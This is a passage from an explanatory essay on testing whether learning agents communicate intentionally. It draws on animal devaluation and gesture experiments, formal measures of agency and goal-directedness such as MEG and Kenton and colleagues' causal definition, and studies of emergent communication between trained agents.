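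Bonard also warns against using the training objective alone to decide whether a system has communicative goals. Some philosophers have denied that language models have such goals, arguing that training only rewards them for predicting text. Bonard replies that a model might acquire intermediate goals in training, such as working out what a writer meant, because pursuing them makes prediction easier. A sender trained on a joint score might likewise acquire intermediate goals that help it raise that score.

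The main difficulty for Bonard's method is that a system can pass a test without having the capacity the test was meant to detect. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows but fail when a cow isn't standing on grass. The language model BERT did about as well as humans on a benchmark of language understanding, then very poorly when researchers changed the wording slightly, because it had been relying on keywords. Bonard recommends tests that differ systematically from the training data. He also discusses Ned Block's thought experiment about a robot that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A test that compares only inputs and outputs would never expose it. Bonard answers that experimenters need finer tests of the steps between input and output, which may include measuring activity inside the network.

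This method can also start from a theory other than Grice's. If a theory requires only that a sender signals for a goal, researchers can test whether the sender knows what its signal does and whether it is sensitive to the value of the result. Psychologists have been testing rats for both capacities since the early 1980s.

### What rats do when the food goes bad

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's act intentional. The act must depend on the animal's knowledge that the act causes a certain outcome, and on the current value of that outcome to the animal. These criteria are behavioural counterparts of the belief and desire in the standard theory of action.

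Experimenters can test whether an animal knows that its action causes an outcome by removing the causal link. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then deliver the same food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the animal gets it, and the animal presses less.

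A test for sensitivity to value makes the outcome less desirable without changing the link between action and outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods repellent by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it produced no food. Rats pressed less if they had learned to avoid the food they had earned by pressing than if they had learned to avoid the free food.

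General sickness or fear can't explain the difference, because every rat had been ill. The rats got no food during the test, so they couldn't learn then that pressing led to something nasty. A rat could only have pressed less by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

*Investigating habits* describes work by Adams in which rats pressed a lever less for food they would refuse to eat, provided their training had not gone far beyond the point of learning the task. After much longer training, rats often carry on pressing. This is the classic evidence that a goal-directed action can become a habit, and it raises the concern that trained networks, which often practise a task millions of times, may also be acting out of habit.

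### Criteria for intentional signals

Pressing a lever involves no recipient, so researchers who study signals need further criteria. Townsend and colleagues propose three conditions for saying that an animal communicates intentionally. It acts with a goal, it directs voluntary signals at a recipient as a means to that goal, and the signals reliably change the recipient's behaviour in a way that serves the goal. A signaller with a goal should stop once it achieves that goal and should otherwise persist, or elaborate by trying a different signal. A signaller that directs its signals at a recipient should also take account of its audience, for instance by gesturing only when the other animal is looking.

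Townsend and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an experiment in which Schel and colleagues presented realistic moving models of snakes to wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. The chimpanzees kept giving alarm calls until the others were safe, regardless of their own safety. Certain calls became more frequent when friends arrived, but not when other chimpanzees did. Townsend and colleagues don't treat the experiment as a complete demonstration because it did not directly measure how the calls changed the listeners' behaviour.

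Leavens, Russell and Hopkins (2005), in *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees*, tested persistence and elaboration. They presented 29 chimpanzees with a banana, which the animals wanted, and commercial chow, which they didn't. After a chimpanzee had tried to communicate, it received the whole banana, half of it, or the chow. The chimpanzees persisted and elaborated unless they received the whole banana, and the researchers concluded that the animals had been communicating about a specific item.

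The chow condition is the most informative. A chimpanzee that signalled only to get some response, or food of any kind, should have stopped when the chow arrived. The half-banana condition is harder to interpret, because seeing the remaining half could have kept the chimpanzee signalling even if it had no goal. Townsend and colleagues raise similar doubts about each marker on its own. An animal may have learned to gesture whenever it sees a face, and it may keep signalling because it is agitated and stop because getting the food calms it. They want several markers to converge on the same signal, and researchers to choose the markers in advance. Practice varies, and according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, some studies have classed a gesture as intentional if it met only one of several criteria. Even a full set of markers has limits. *Intentional gestural communication amongst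 red-capped mangabeys (Cercocebus torquatus)* notes that such studies show at most that an animal behaves as if it had a goal in mind.

Cognition and Culture's *Exit Ghost?*, a reply to Townsend and colleagues, also objects that their approach leaves out what is special about communication. It compares words with lures. Animals that follow lures would do better to ignore them, whereas something in the human brain arguably evolved to be receptive to words. According to the reply, the Gricean view explains what that something might be. The comparison is less of a problem for RL agents with a shared reward, because training shapes the receiver to respond and both agents benefit when it does.

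For the same reason, a trained pair meets the condition about changing the recipient's behaviour almost automatically, so whether it passes the test depends mainly on the other two conditions. "Voluntary" is hard to apply to a network. Townsend and colleagues cite the linguist James Hurford's suggestion that researchers should describe an animal's calls as voluntary only if the circumstances that trigger them are too complicated to be specified in its genes. This criterion works poorly for large networks, because training can build in responses to extremely complicated circumstances.

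### A scout, a fetcher and worthless food

A devaluation test for a pair of RL agents might work like this. A scout can see two rooms, one with food and the other with water. A fetcher can't see into either room and has time for one trip. The scout sends A or B, and both agents receive the value of whatever the fetcher brings back, which is 10 points for food and 4 for water. In training, they learn a code in which the scout sends A if the food is on the left and B if it is on the right, and the fetcher goes left on A and right on B. The experimenter then makes food worthless without retraining either agent. When the food is on the left, sending A now earns nothing and sending B earns 4 points.

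The water gives the scout something better to do once it stops valuing food. If food were the only reward and signalling carried no penalty, the scout would still have no reason to stop signalling, so continued signalling would prove nothing.

The scout also needs a way to learn that food has lost its value. Rats learn this by eating the food and falling ill. A policy doesn't usually take the reward as an input, so if experimenters change the reward and freeze the weights, the scout can't learn of the change. Failing the test would then be as uninformative as it would be for a rat that didn't know its food had gone bad. A simple fix is to show the scout a display of the current values of food and water, both in training and in the test.

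The fetcher shouldn't see this display, because both agents could then adjust sensibly and still score zero. Suppose the fetcher saw it and took B to mean "food on the right". If the food was on the left, the scout would send B to steer the fetcher towards the water on the right. The fetcher would instead go left to avoid the worthless food, and would bring back that food.

Three kinds of scout would respond as follows.

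- **A habit.** This scout trained with the display fixed at 10 and 4, so it never had any reason to use the numbers. It keeps sending A when the food is on the left. A neural network may also react erratically to numbers it has never seen, so experimenters should look for a consistent switch to the water and not just for any change.
- **A planner.** This scout works out that A sends the fetcher left to food worth 0 and that B sends it right to water worth 4, and it sends B in the very first episode.
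- **A policy trained on many reward settings.** In training, the display sometimes favoured food and sometimes water. This scout also sends B at once, but it may not be predicting anything.

Even an urn sender could pass in the last of these ways if it had four urns, one for each combination of where the food is and which item is worth more. In training, the urn for "food on the left, water worth more" fills up with B balls. When the value of food drops to 0, the sender draws from that urn and gets the right answer. The experimenters treat this as devaluation, but the sender was already trained on this situation. The rats had no comparable practice at pressing for food that had made them ill.

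Unfamiliar values on the display would not fix this. A network that has learned to compare two numbers can do so with new ones, which shows sensitivity to value but not knowledge of what the signals do. A better test varies the causal link as well. Suppose some fetchers use the reverse code, and the scout sees how its current fetcher responds to a practice signal before each episode. There are then eight situations:

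| Food is on the | Worth more | Fetcher goes left on | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | food | A | A |
| left | food | B | B |
| left | water | A | B |
| left | water | B | A |
| right | food | A | B |
| right | food | B | A |
| right | water | A | A |
| right | water | B | B |

Experimenters could train a scout on the first seven and test it on the last. Changing any one of the three facts reverses the best signal, so the three trained situations most like the missing one all call for A, while the right signal is B. A table of learned responses has no entry for this case, and a scout that goes by resemblance will choose A. A scout that works out which room it wants, and then which signal sends this fetcher there, will choose B. A guess would be right half the time, so it would be worth training eight scouts, each with a different row missing. Guessing would get all eight right only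 once in 256 attempts.

Passing would be good evidence that the scout combines what it has learned about values with what it has learned about its partner, as the rats seem to have done. It wouldn't be proof, because the network might have learned only that each change reverses the answer, without representing rooms or fetchers at all. Failing would be weaker evidence against a goal, because the scout might just be bad at combining three facts. If a scout has been trained on all eight rows, the test no longer shows how it handles new cases, so a result means little without a record of the cases used in training.

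### Changing the listener

Further tests based on the field criteria would keep the rooms the same and change the fetcher. Suppose food is worth 10 points again, each signal takes 1 point from the pair's score, and a fetcher that hears nothing picks a room at random. With an ordinary fetcher, signalling yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and silence yields 7 on average, so the pair does better by signalling.

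If the fetcher is absent, signaling loses a point and gains nothing. A scout that signals in order to move the fetcher should therefore stay silent, whereas one that has only learned to send A when food is on the left will send it anyway. The penalty is essential here too, because without it the first scout would have no reason to stay silent.

If the fetcher has already seen where the food is, the reward is 10 if the scout stays silent and 9 if it signals. The food arrives either way, much as it does for the rats when experimenters break the link between lever and food. A scout that falls silent might be keeping track of what its partner knows, or it might only have learned that signalling after the fetcher has looked into a room lowers the reward. To distinguish these, experimenters could let the fetcher look into a room and then swap the contents. A scout that tracked the fetcher's information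 should start signalling again, because that information would now be wrong.

Researchers can test persistence and elaboration by making the fetcher mishear signals, provided the scout can watch it walk and signal again before it reaches a room. If noise garbles one signal and the fetcher sets off the wrong way, a scout that is trying to get it to the food should repeat the signal, then stop when the fetcher turns round. A scout following a fixed rule such as "send A while the food is on the left and the fetcher isn't heading there" would do the same, as would the agitated chimpanzee. The two scouts should behave differently if the fetcher always hears A as B and B as A. The scout following the fixed rule will keep sending A, while the one trying to get the fetcher to the food should notice that A isn't working and try B.

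Townsend and colleagues also recommend interfering with the goal, so that the animal reaches it early or late. Experimenters could deliver the food before the fetcher has moved. They could also have the fetcher return with half the food, or with water, as Leavens and colleagues did with the banana and the chow. A scout that wants the food fetched should stop signaling when it arrives early, and signal again after half a delivery if the rest is still worth another signal.

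In most joint training, the fetcher is always present, uninformed and able to hear properly, so a scout has no chance to learn how to signal to other types of listener. Failure would therefore be unsurprising, and success after practice with every type would raise the same problem as before. The strongest evidence would be a correct response to a combination that the scout had never met, such as an informed fetcher in an episode where water is worth more. These tests could show that a scout signals in order to move the fetcher, but not that it wants the fetcher to recognise this, which Grice's full standard also requires.

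The experiments reported above used animals, and Bonard's examples are language models, so they don't show how a trained scout would perform on such tests. Someone may already have tried them on RL agents. The usual checks on emergent communication, for positive signalling and positive listening, can't replace these tests, because the urns pass both checks.

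## Formal definitions and measures of agency

Psychologists test animals for one behaviour at a time, and the experimenter decides what counts as a pass. Other researchers have looked for a definition of agency that anyone could apply to any system by calculation, usually starting from Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

Dennett describes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and its physical make-up. From the design stance, one relies on what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

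Three proposals aim to make this testable, and the two-state signalling game can illustrate all three. In this example, the listener always does act 1 when it receives A and act 2 when it receives B, so the right message is A in state 1 and B in state 2.

### The agent-or-device test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its actions mostly serve. A thermostat fits both about equally well, since "if it's too cold, start heating" is roughly as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

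P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is the same probability averaged over all the device rules. Each goal has an unknown error rate, so an agent need not pursue its goal perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device rules could react only to the cell in front of the triangle and its last move, while each agent description had one balloon as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell to about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about 1 in 1,000. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. When it headed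 for one balloon and then turned towards another, it was classified as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise.

Suppose the observer watches the sender for 20 rounds, ten in each state, and every message is right. Under the device hypothesis, the observer has to learn the sender's habits separately for each state. The first message in a state has probability 1/2, the next 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11 for each state, or 1/121 in all. Under the agent hypothesis, the sender has the single goal of matching act to state, and the observer has to learn only how reliable the sender is. The probabilities run from 1/2 up to 20/21 and multiply to 1/21. The probability that the sender is an agent is then (1/21) / (1/21 + 1/121), or about 85 per cent.

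That result depends heavily on how the observer sets up the hypotheses. Suppose the observer considers four device rules (the right code, the reverse code, always A and always B) and four goals (a match, a mismatch, act 1 and act 2), each with one overall error rate. Each goal now implies exactly the same actions as one of the rules, so the probability stays at 50 per cent however long the observer watches.

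Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly object in *Discovering Agents* that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't describe them more briefly than a rule does. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident.

The test is more informative when behaviour is complicated. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mostly take a huge list of weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A large signalling network might count as an agent for the same reason. But a second network trained only to copy its signals would get the same probability of being an agent, so the test can't show whether learning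 history matters to agency.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm meets this definition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

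Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The mouse should choose right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the mouse slips most of the time.

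To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a "mechanism", which determines how that variable depends on its causes. In the signalling example, the sender's code is the mechanism for the message, the listener's code for the act, and the scoring rule for the win.

1. Change one mechanism, hold all the others fixed except the one under study, and give any learning time to finish. If the mechanism under study changes, record a dependence.
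2. Check whether the dependence survives when the changed variable no longer affects anything further on. The sender's code still responds to the scoring rule when nothing depends on the win, so the sender seeks the win for itself. Its response to the listener's code disappears if the act no longer affects the win, so the act matters only as a means.
3. Check whether the dependence disappears when the system's own output has no effects. If the listener ignores messages, the sender's code should stop responding to the scoring rule.
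4. Classify the message as a decision and the win as the utility it serves, and group connected decisions and utilities into one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

If the listener instead does act 2 on A and act 1 on B, a sender with frozen weights that has only learned the old code keeps sending A in state 1. It loses every round, so it fails the test. If training continues, the sender learns to send B in state 1 and passes. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy is generally not an agent, but hold that the policy together with its training process is. Likewise, a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. The thermostat together with the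 process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

On this definition, the agent may include more than the network that sends the messages, such as the program that computes the reward and the algorithm that updates the weights. Experimenters could find out which parts belong to the agent by repeating the swap with different parts switched off. If a sender with frozen weights changes its code after observing the listener's response to a practice signal, the adaptation happens within the network. If the sender changes its code only when training is on, the training process is part of what adapts. If training restarts only because an engineer notices the falling score, the adapting system includes the engineer, and the goal might be the engineer's.

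The urn learner also meets the causal definition. If it starts with fresh urns and a listener who uses the reverse code, its urns fill up with balls for that code. Butlin's account excludes this learner because its signals don't affect the next situation it faces, so the causal definition is more permissive here. The causal definition also doesn't depend on how fast a system learns, because Kenton and colleagues look at a mechanism only once learning has settled.

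In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A planning sender might switch codes after one observation. A sender whose urn holds half a million balls for the old code would also pass the yes-or-no test eventually, but only after an enormous number of further plays.

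### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the causal definition gives different answers depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. They also want a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does:

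MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

- **π** is the policy under test, and **U** is the utility function, which expresses the proposed goal.
- **D** is a decision, and **Pa_D** is what the system observes when it makes that decision. The sum runs over all its decisions.
- **Π_U** is a set of model policies. For every level of success that is possible on U, it contains the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible (if several tie, it contains them all). Randomness here is entropy, which gives the measure its name. The set includes clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as perfect ones.
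- **ln π\*(D | Pa_D)** is the logarithm of the probability that a model policy gives to the choice the system made.
- **|dom(D)|** is the number of options, so ln(1/|dom(D)|) is the logarithm of the probability under random guessing.
- **E_π** averages over what the tested system does, and **max** selects the model policy that predicts it best.

For the sender with the obedient listener, each model policy sends the right message with some probability q, which is the same in both states. If the real sender is right with probability p, the average log-probability is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, and random guessing scores ln(1/2), so

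MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

For a perfect sender, p = 1, so the first two terms are zero and the sum is ln 2, or about 0.693. For a sender that is right 80 per cent of the time, the sum is −0.1785 − 0.3219 + 0.6931, or about 0.193. MacDermott and colleagues also propose a signed version that is negative for a policy that does worse than random choice.

| Sender | Listener | Wins | MEG | Signed MEG |
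|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | obeys | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| right 80% of the time | obeys | 80% | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| random | obeys | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| always sends A | obeys | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| always wrong | obeys | 0% | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| any | ignores messages | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the listener ignores the messages, every sender does equally well. The most random way to reach that level of success is to guess, so Π_U contains only the random policy and every sender scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove the general result that no system scores above zero for a goal it can't affect. However, MEG doesn't measure how much a sender achieves, because a very small effect is enough for a full score. If the listener obeyed 51 per cent of the time, a perfect sender would still score the full 0.693, because always sending the right message would be the only way to get the best possible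 result.

The always-wrong sender scores 0.693 because a model policy that avoids wins predicts its messages perfectly. Being wrong every time is as unlikely to be an accident as being right every time. MacDermott and colleagues use the unsigned measure for simplicity, but the signed version seems better for judging cooperation, since a sender that reliably makes its partner lose is not helping.

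In an urn learner, the sender's MEG score starts at 0. It is about 0.014 after the first win and approaches 0.693, the maximum for a single choice between two messages, as the code settles. A planning sender with the same code gets the same score, as would a network trained to copy it. On Dennett's view, this needn't be a fault, because attributing a goal helps equally in predicting all three. But if agency requires something more inside the system, a high MEG score can't show that it is there.

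MEG also depends on which goals the observer tests. A sender that always sends A scores 0 for matching act to state but 0.693 for getting the listener to do act 1. When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. If the class is broad enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. For a sender, the target should be something beyond the message, such as the listener's act or the win.

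Even then, the score may not show which of those the sender is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. The sender affects the win only through the listener's act, so it must score at least as high for some goal defined over the state and the act as it does for winning. This makes it hard to use MEG as evidence of communicative intention, because a sender that cares only about points will also look as though it wants the listener to do the right thing.

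MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first made the policy choose an increasing share of its moves at random. The policy scored 2.4 for the goal set by the reward when a tenth of its moves were random, and the score fell almost to zero as that share rose.

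They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and tested an optimal policy at each size. The score for the reward's goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many more policies do well on an easy task. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, a narrower goal than the reward's. This is some evidence that the method can detect a goal the designers didn't specify, though only on a very small problem.

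The unsigned score has another limitation, which appears when the listener's responses are swapped. A frozen sender that was always right is now always wrong, but it still scores 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, and suggest that measuring it under interventions might help to separate true goals from spurious ones. With the signed version, a frozen sender would go from 0.693 to −0.693 after the swap, while a sender that adapted would return to 0.693. This would combine Kenton's test with a score and show how long the recovery took.

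### Goals that behaviour doesn't reveal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In three of their counterexamples, behaviour can't distinguish a system that has the goal from one that doesn't. In the first, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse and can't move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

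A sender with a deaf listener is in the same position. A trapped miner who taps on a pipe that nobody can hear is trying to be rescued, but would score 0 on MEG for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that MEG measures the evidence for goal-directedness, and that a system may have a goal without showing evidence of it. Experimenters can look for better evidence by giving the sender a listener who can hear. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves mention a method published in 2025 by Everitt and colleagues, which first estimates what a system is capable of and then compares its behaviour with the best that those capabilities allow. This helps to distinguish a system that doesn't pursue a goal from one that can't reach it.

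Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and it might want the cheese now or be content to get it later. A sender might likewise want a matching act, a high score or an obedient partner. Experiments can rule out some candidates, as the experiment with bananas and chow did for chimpanzees, but a finer distinction is always possible. This seems a good reason not to claim to have found the exact goal, but a weaker reason to doubt that there is one, since the same problem arises for a person who goes to the kitchen for some cheese.

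### Two mice, and pairs that share a reward

Rajcic and Søgaard's most relevant example has two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and observe what the other decides, and they move simultaneously. If each decision affects the other, the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from a causal graph no longer works.

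When the mice compete, the graph is not the only difficulty. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must reason about the first mouse's reasoning to judge whether the first is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that accounting for mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable.

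Part of this problem disappears in a signalling game because the listener acts after the sender. The state affects the message and the message affects the act, so there is no causal loop. Even when both sides talk, each message can only respond to earlier ones, so giving every time step its own variables removes the loop. The calculation is then well defined, though it may still be too large to carry out.

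In Rajcic and Søgaard's cooperative version, both mice benefit when either finds the cheese, and they treat each mouse's utility as independent of the other's decision. When agents communicate, however, the sender's best code depends on the listener's code and vice versa, even if they cooperate fully. If both use the same perfect code, each has a signed score of 0.693. If the listener uses the reverse code, each scores −0.693, although neither code is worse than the other. A sender's score therefore depends partly on its listener. One remedy is to score each sender with a range of listeners and report the results separately.

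One could also treat the pair as a single agent. Kenton's procedure does this when two agents share one utility, because it groups all the decisions that serve the same utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure wrongly merges a human and a robot that cooperate for a shared reward. Most experiments on emergent communication also use a shared reward, so the procedure would merge their senders and listeners too.

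It should be possible to separate the sender and the listener if each receives its own copy of the reward. An experimenter could then change only the listener's copy so that it rewards mismatches. If the listener's code is held fixed, this change should not affect what the sender learns, so the procedure would find two agents with separate utilities. If one training signal passes through both networks, there may be no separate copies to change, which fits the idea that a pair with a continuous channel is really one network.

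MEG can also be applied to the pair as a whole by treating the message and the act as two decisions with one goal. A pair with a perfect code then scores 2 ln 2, or 1.386, which is the sum of the partners' separate scores. If the sender follows a perfect code but the listener acts at random, they win half the time, as two random players would, and each scores 0 separately. The best model of this pair has each partner following the code 75 per cent of the time. Compared with guessing, this model predicts the sender's messages better, by ln 1.5 or 0.405, and the listener's acts worse, by 0.144. The pair therefore scores about 0.26 as a group even though it performs no better than chance. The signed version gives 0. Anyone who measures a group this way should also check how much its members' behaviour contributes to the result.

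### Is agency real if it depends on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that all such choices are unavoidable. They start from conditions close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that a system meets each one only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about how to look at the system.

- **Boundary.** Someone studying a learning algorithm could count its random-number generator and the whole of its neural network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers. The best policy can differ depending on the choice.
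- **Source of action.** Kenton's procedure may find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- **Goal.** Any system can be described as though it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees, and a rock may "want" to convince everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptive in one sense. It also always gives the same output for the same input, which in another sense is not adaptive at all.

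The last point describes the frozen sender, which adapts its message to the state but not its code to the listener. Whether that counts as adaptation depends on which kind of change one means. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They think a measure of goal-directedness captures only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They still think such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They recommend simulating many interacting agents to see how goal-directed behaviour arises.

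However, being relative to a frame doesn't generally make a property unreal. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground. Both speeds are real, and someone who gets either wrong is mistaken. In the same way, whether the sender adapts is a matter of fact once an experimenter has specified the sender, the goal and the change to the listener. The post by MacDermott and colleagues gives a harmless example of this relativity. A man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still do things the model leaves out, such as walking around his garden.

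The comparison with motion is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has given such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to choose between frames. This would rule out many of the silly goals. Saying that the rock wants to look like a rock, for example, predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. But "it follows the code" and "it is trying to win" make different predictions about what a sender will do when the listener changes, so an experiment can favour one over the other.

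Prediction won't settle every choice of frame. Two people can agree on everything that will happen after the swap, yet disagree about whether the agent includes the training process or is only the network. The answer may reasonably depend on why they want to know. For example, a frozen sender copied to another computer leaves its training process behind, so predicting what the copy will do there requires testing the network alone.

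## Experiments with agents that learn their own signals

The scouts and senders in the last two sections were mostly thought experiments, but researchers have trained many real ones. The usual evidence that they communicate is that agents with a channel earn more reward than agents without one. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept that such a gain shows the channel has some effect, provided that both groups trained from scratch. Cutting off the messages of a trained pair is less informative, because a network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input. Even when both groups train from scratch, the gain doesn't show which messages mattered, and it is weak evidence of agency, since the urns in the Lewis game also do better with a channel than without.

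Lowe and colleagues recommend checking separately for positive signalling and positive listening. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than it would if the message were blank. Both definitions are loose, and most agents with a communication channel meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to measure how strongly they do.

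### Messages that no receiver used

Lowe and colleagues found that positive signalling can occur without positive listening, even though an agent would seem to have no reason to signal if nobody responded. They trained pairs of agents on games in which a table of payoffs determines what each agent earns. Every round has new random payoffs, which both agents can see. Each agent sends the other one symbol, and then both act at the same time. Their interests only partly overlap.

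After training, the symbols predicted the sender's next action well. In the smallest game, one agent's messages matched its next action so clearly that an observer would naturally say it was announcing its intentions.

Lowe and colleagues then trained other pairs with a scrambled channel. Each agent received a random symbol regardless of what its partner sent, so no message could affect anything during training or afterwards. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is 0 if the two are unrelated.

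| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled channel | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for acts and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows suggest why messages correlate with acts. In the standard design, an agent has a single network whose shared layers process the payoffs and feed two small output layers, one that chooses the act and one that chooses the message. For the agent to choose acts well, the shared layers have to sort situations by which act is best. The message layer receives the same sorted output, so its symbols line up with the acts even if its own weights are random and never change. When messages came from a separate network, the correlation almost vanished.

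Receivers made little use of the messages even when the channel worked. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89 per cent of the two-act games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-act games. A network trained to predict an agent's act did about as well without the agent's message as with it, because the act could already be predicted from the payoffs.

The scrambled games are a harder case for believers in agency than the urn game, where the urns' signals at least have a function. The signals in the scrambled games look like declarations of intent, but they never brought anything about, so they have neither a goal nor a function.

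### Measuring what a message changes

To find out whether a receiver is listening, an experimenter can replace the message, hold everything else in the situation fixed, and see how far the probabilities of the receiver's acts move. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication. For messages m and acts a, it is

Σ p(m) Σ p(a | m) log₂ [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where the first sum runs over messages and the second over acts.

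Suppose a listener picks act A 90 per cent of the time after one message and 10 per cent of the time after the other, and the messages are equally frequent. Overall it picks A half the time. The first message contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.763 − 0.232, or 0.53 bits. By symmetry the second contributes the same, so the average influence is 0.53 bits. For a listener that ignores the messages, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the influence is 0. A listener that always picked A after one message and never after the other would score 1 bit.

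The measured influence of a message can depend on whether the situation is held fixed. A sensible listener might reverse its responses whenever the payoffs reverse. Within each kind of round, the messages would still have an influence of 0.53 bits, but if the experimenter pools the rounds, act A follows each message half the time and the measured influence is 0. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to criticise an earlier measure computed from pooled data. An experimenter can also find influence where there is none. When both agents can see the payoffs, a message and the listener's act may go together only because both depend on the payoffs. The experimenter can detect this by replacing the message and checking whether the act changes.

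### Influence in both directions

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, used a measure of this kind on a game that is closer to a conversation. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, each described by a list of properties. The agents take turns either picking a tool, which ends the game, or sending one of ten symbols to their partner. Both receive a reward of 1 if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit. Which agent sees the fruit and which goes first are random, so each agent has to learn both roles.

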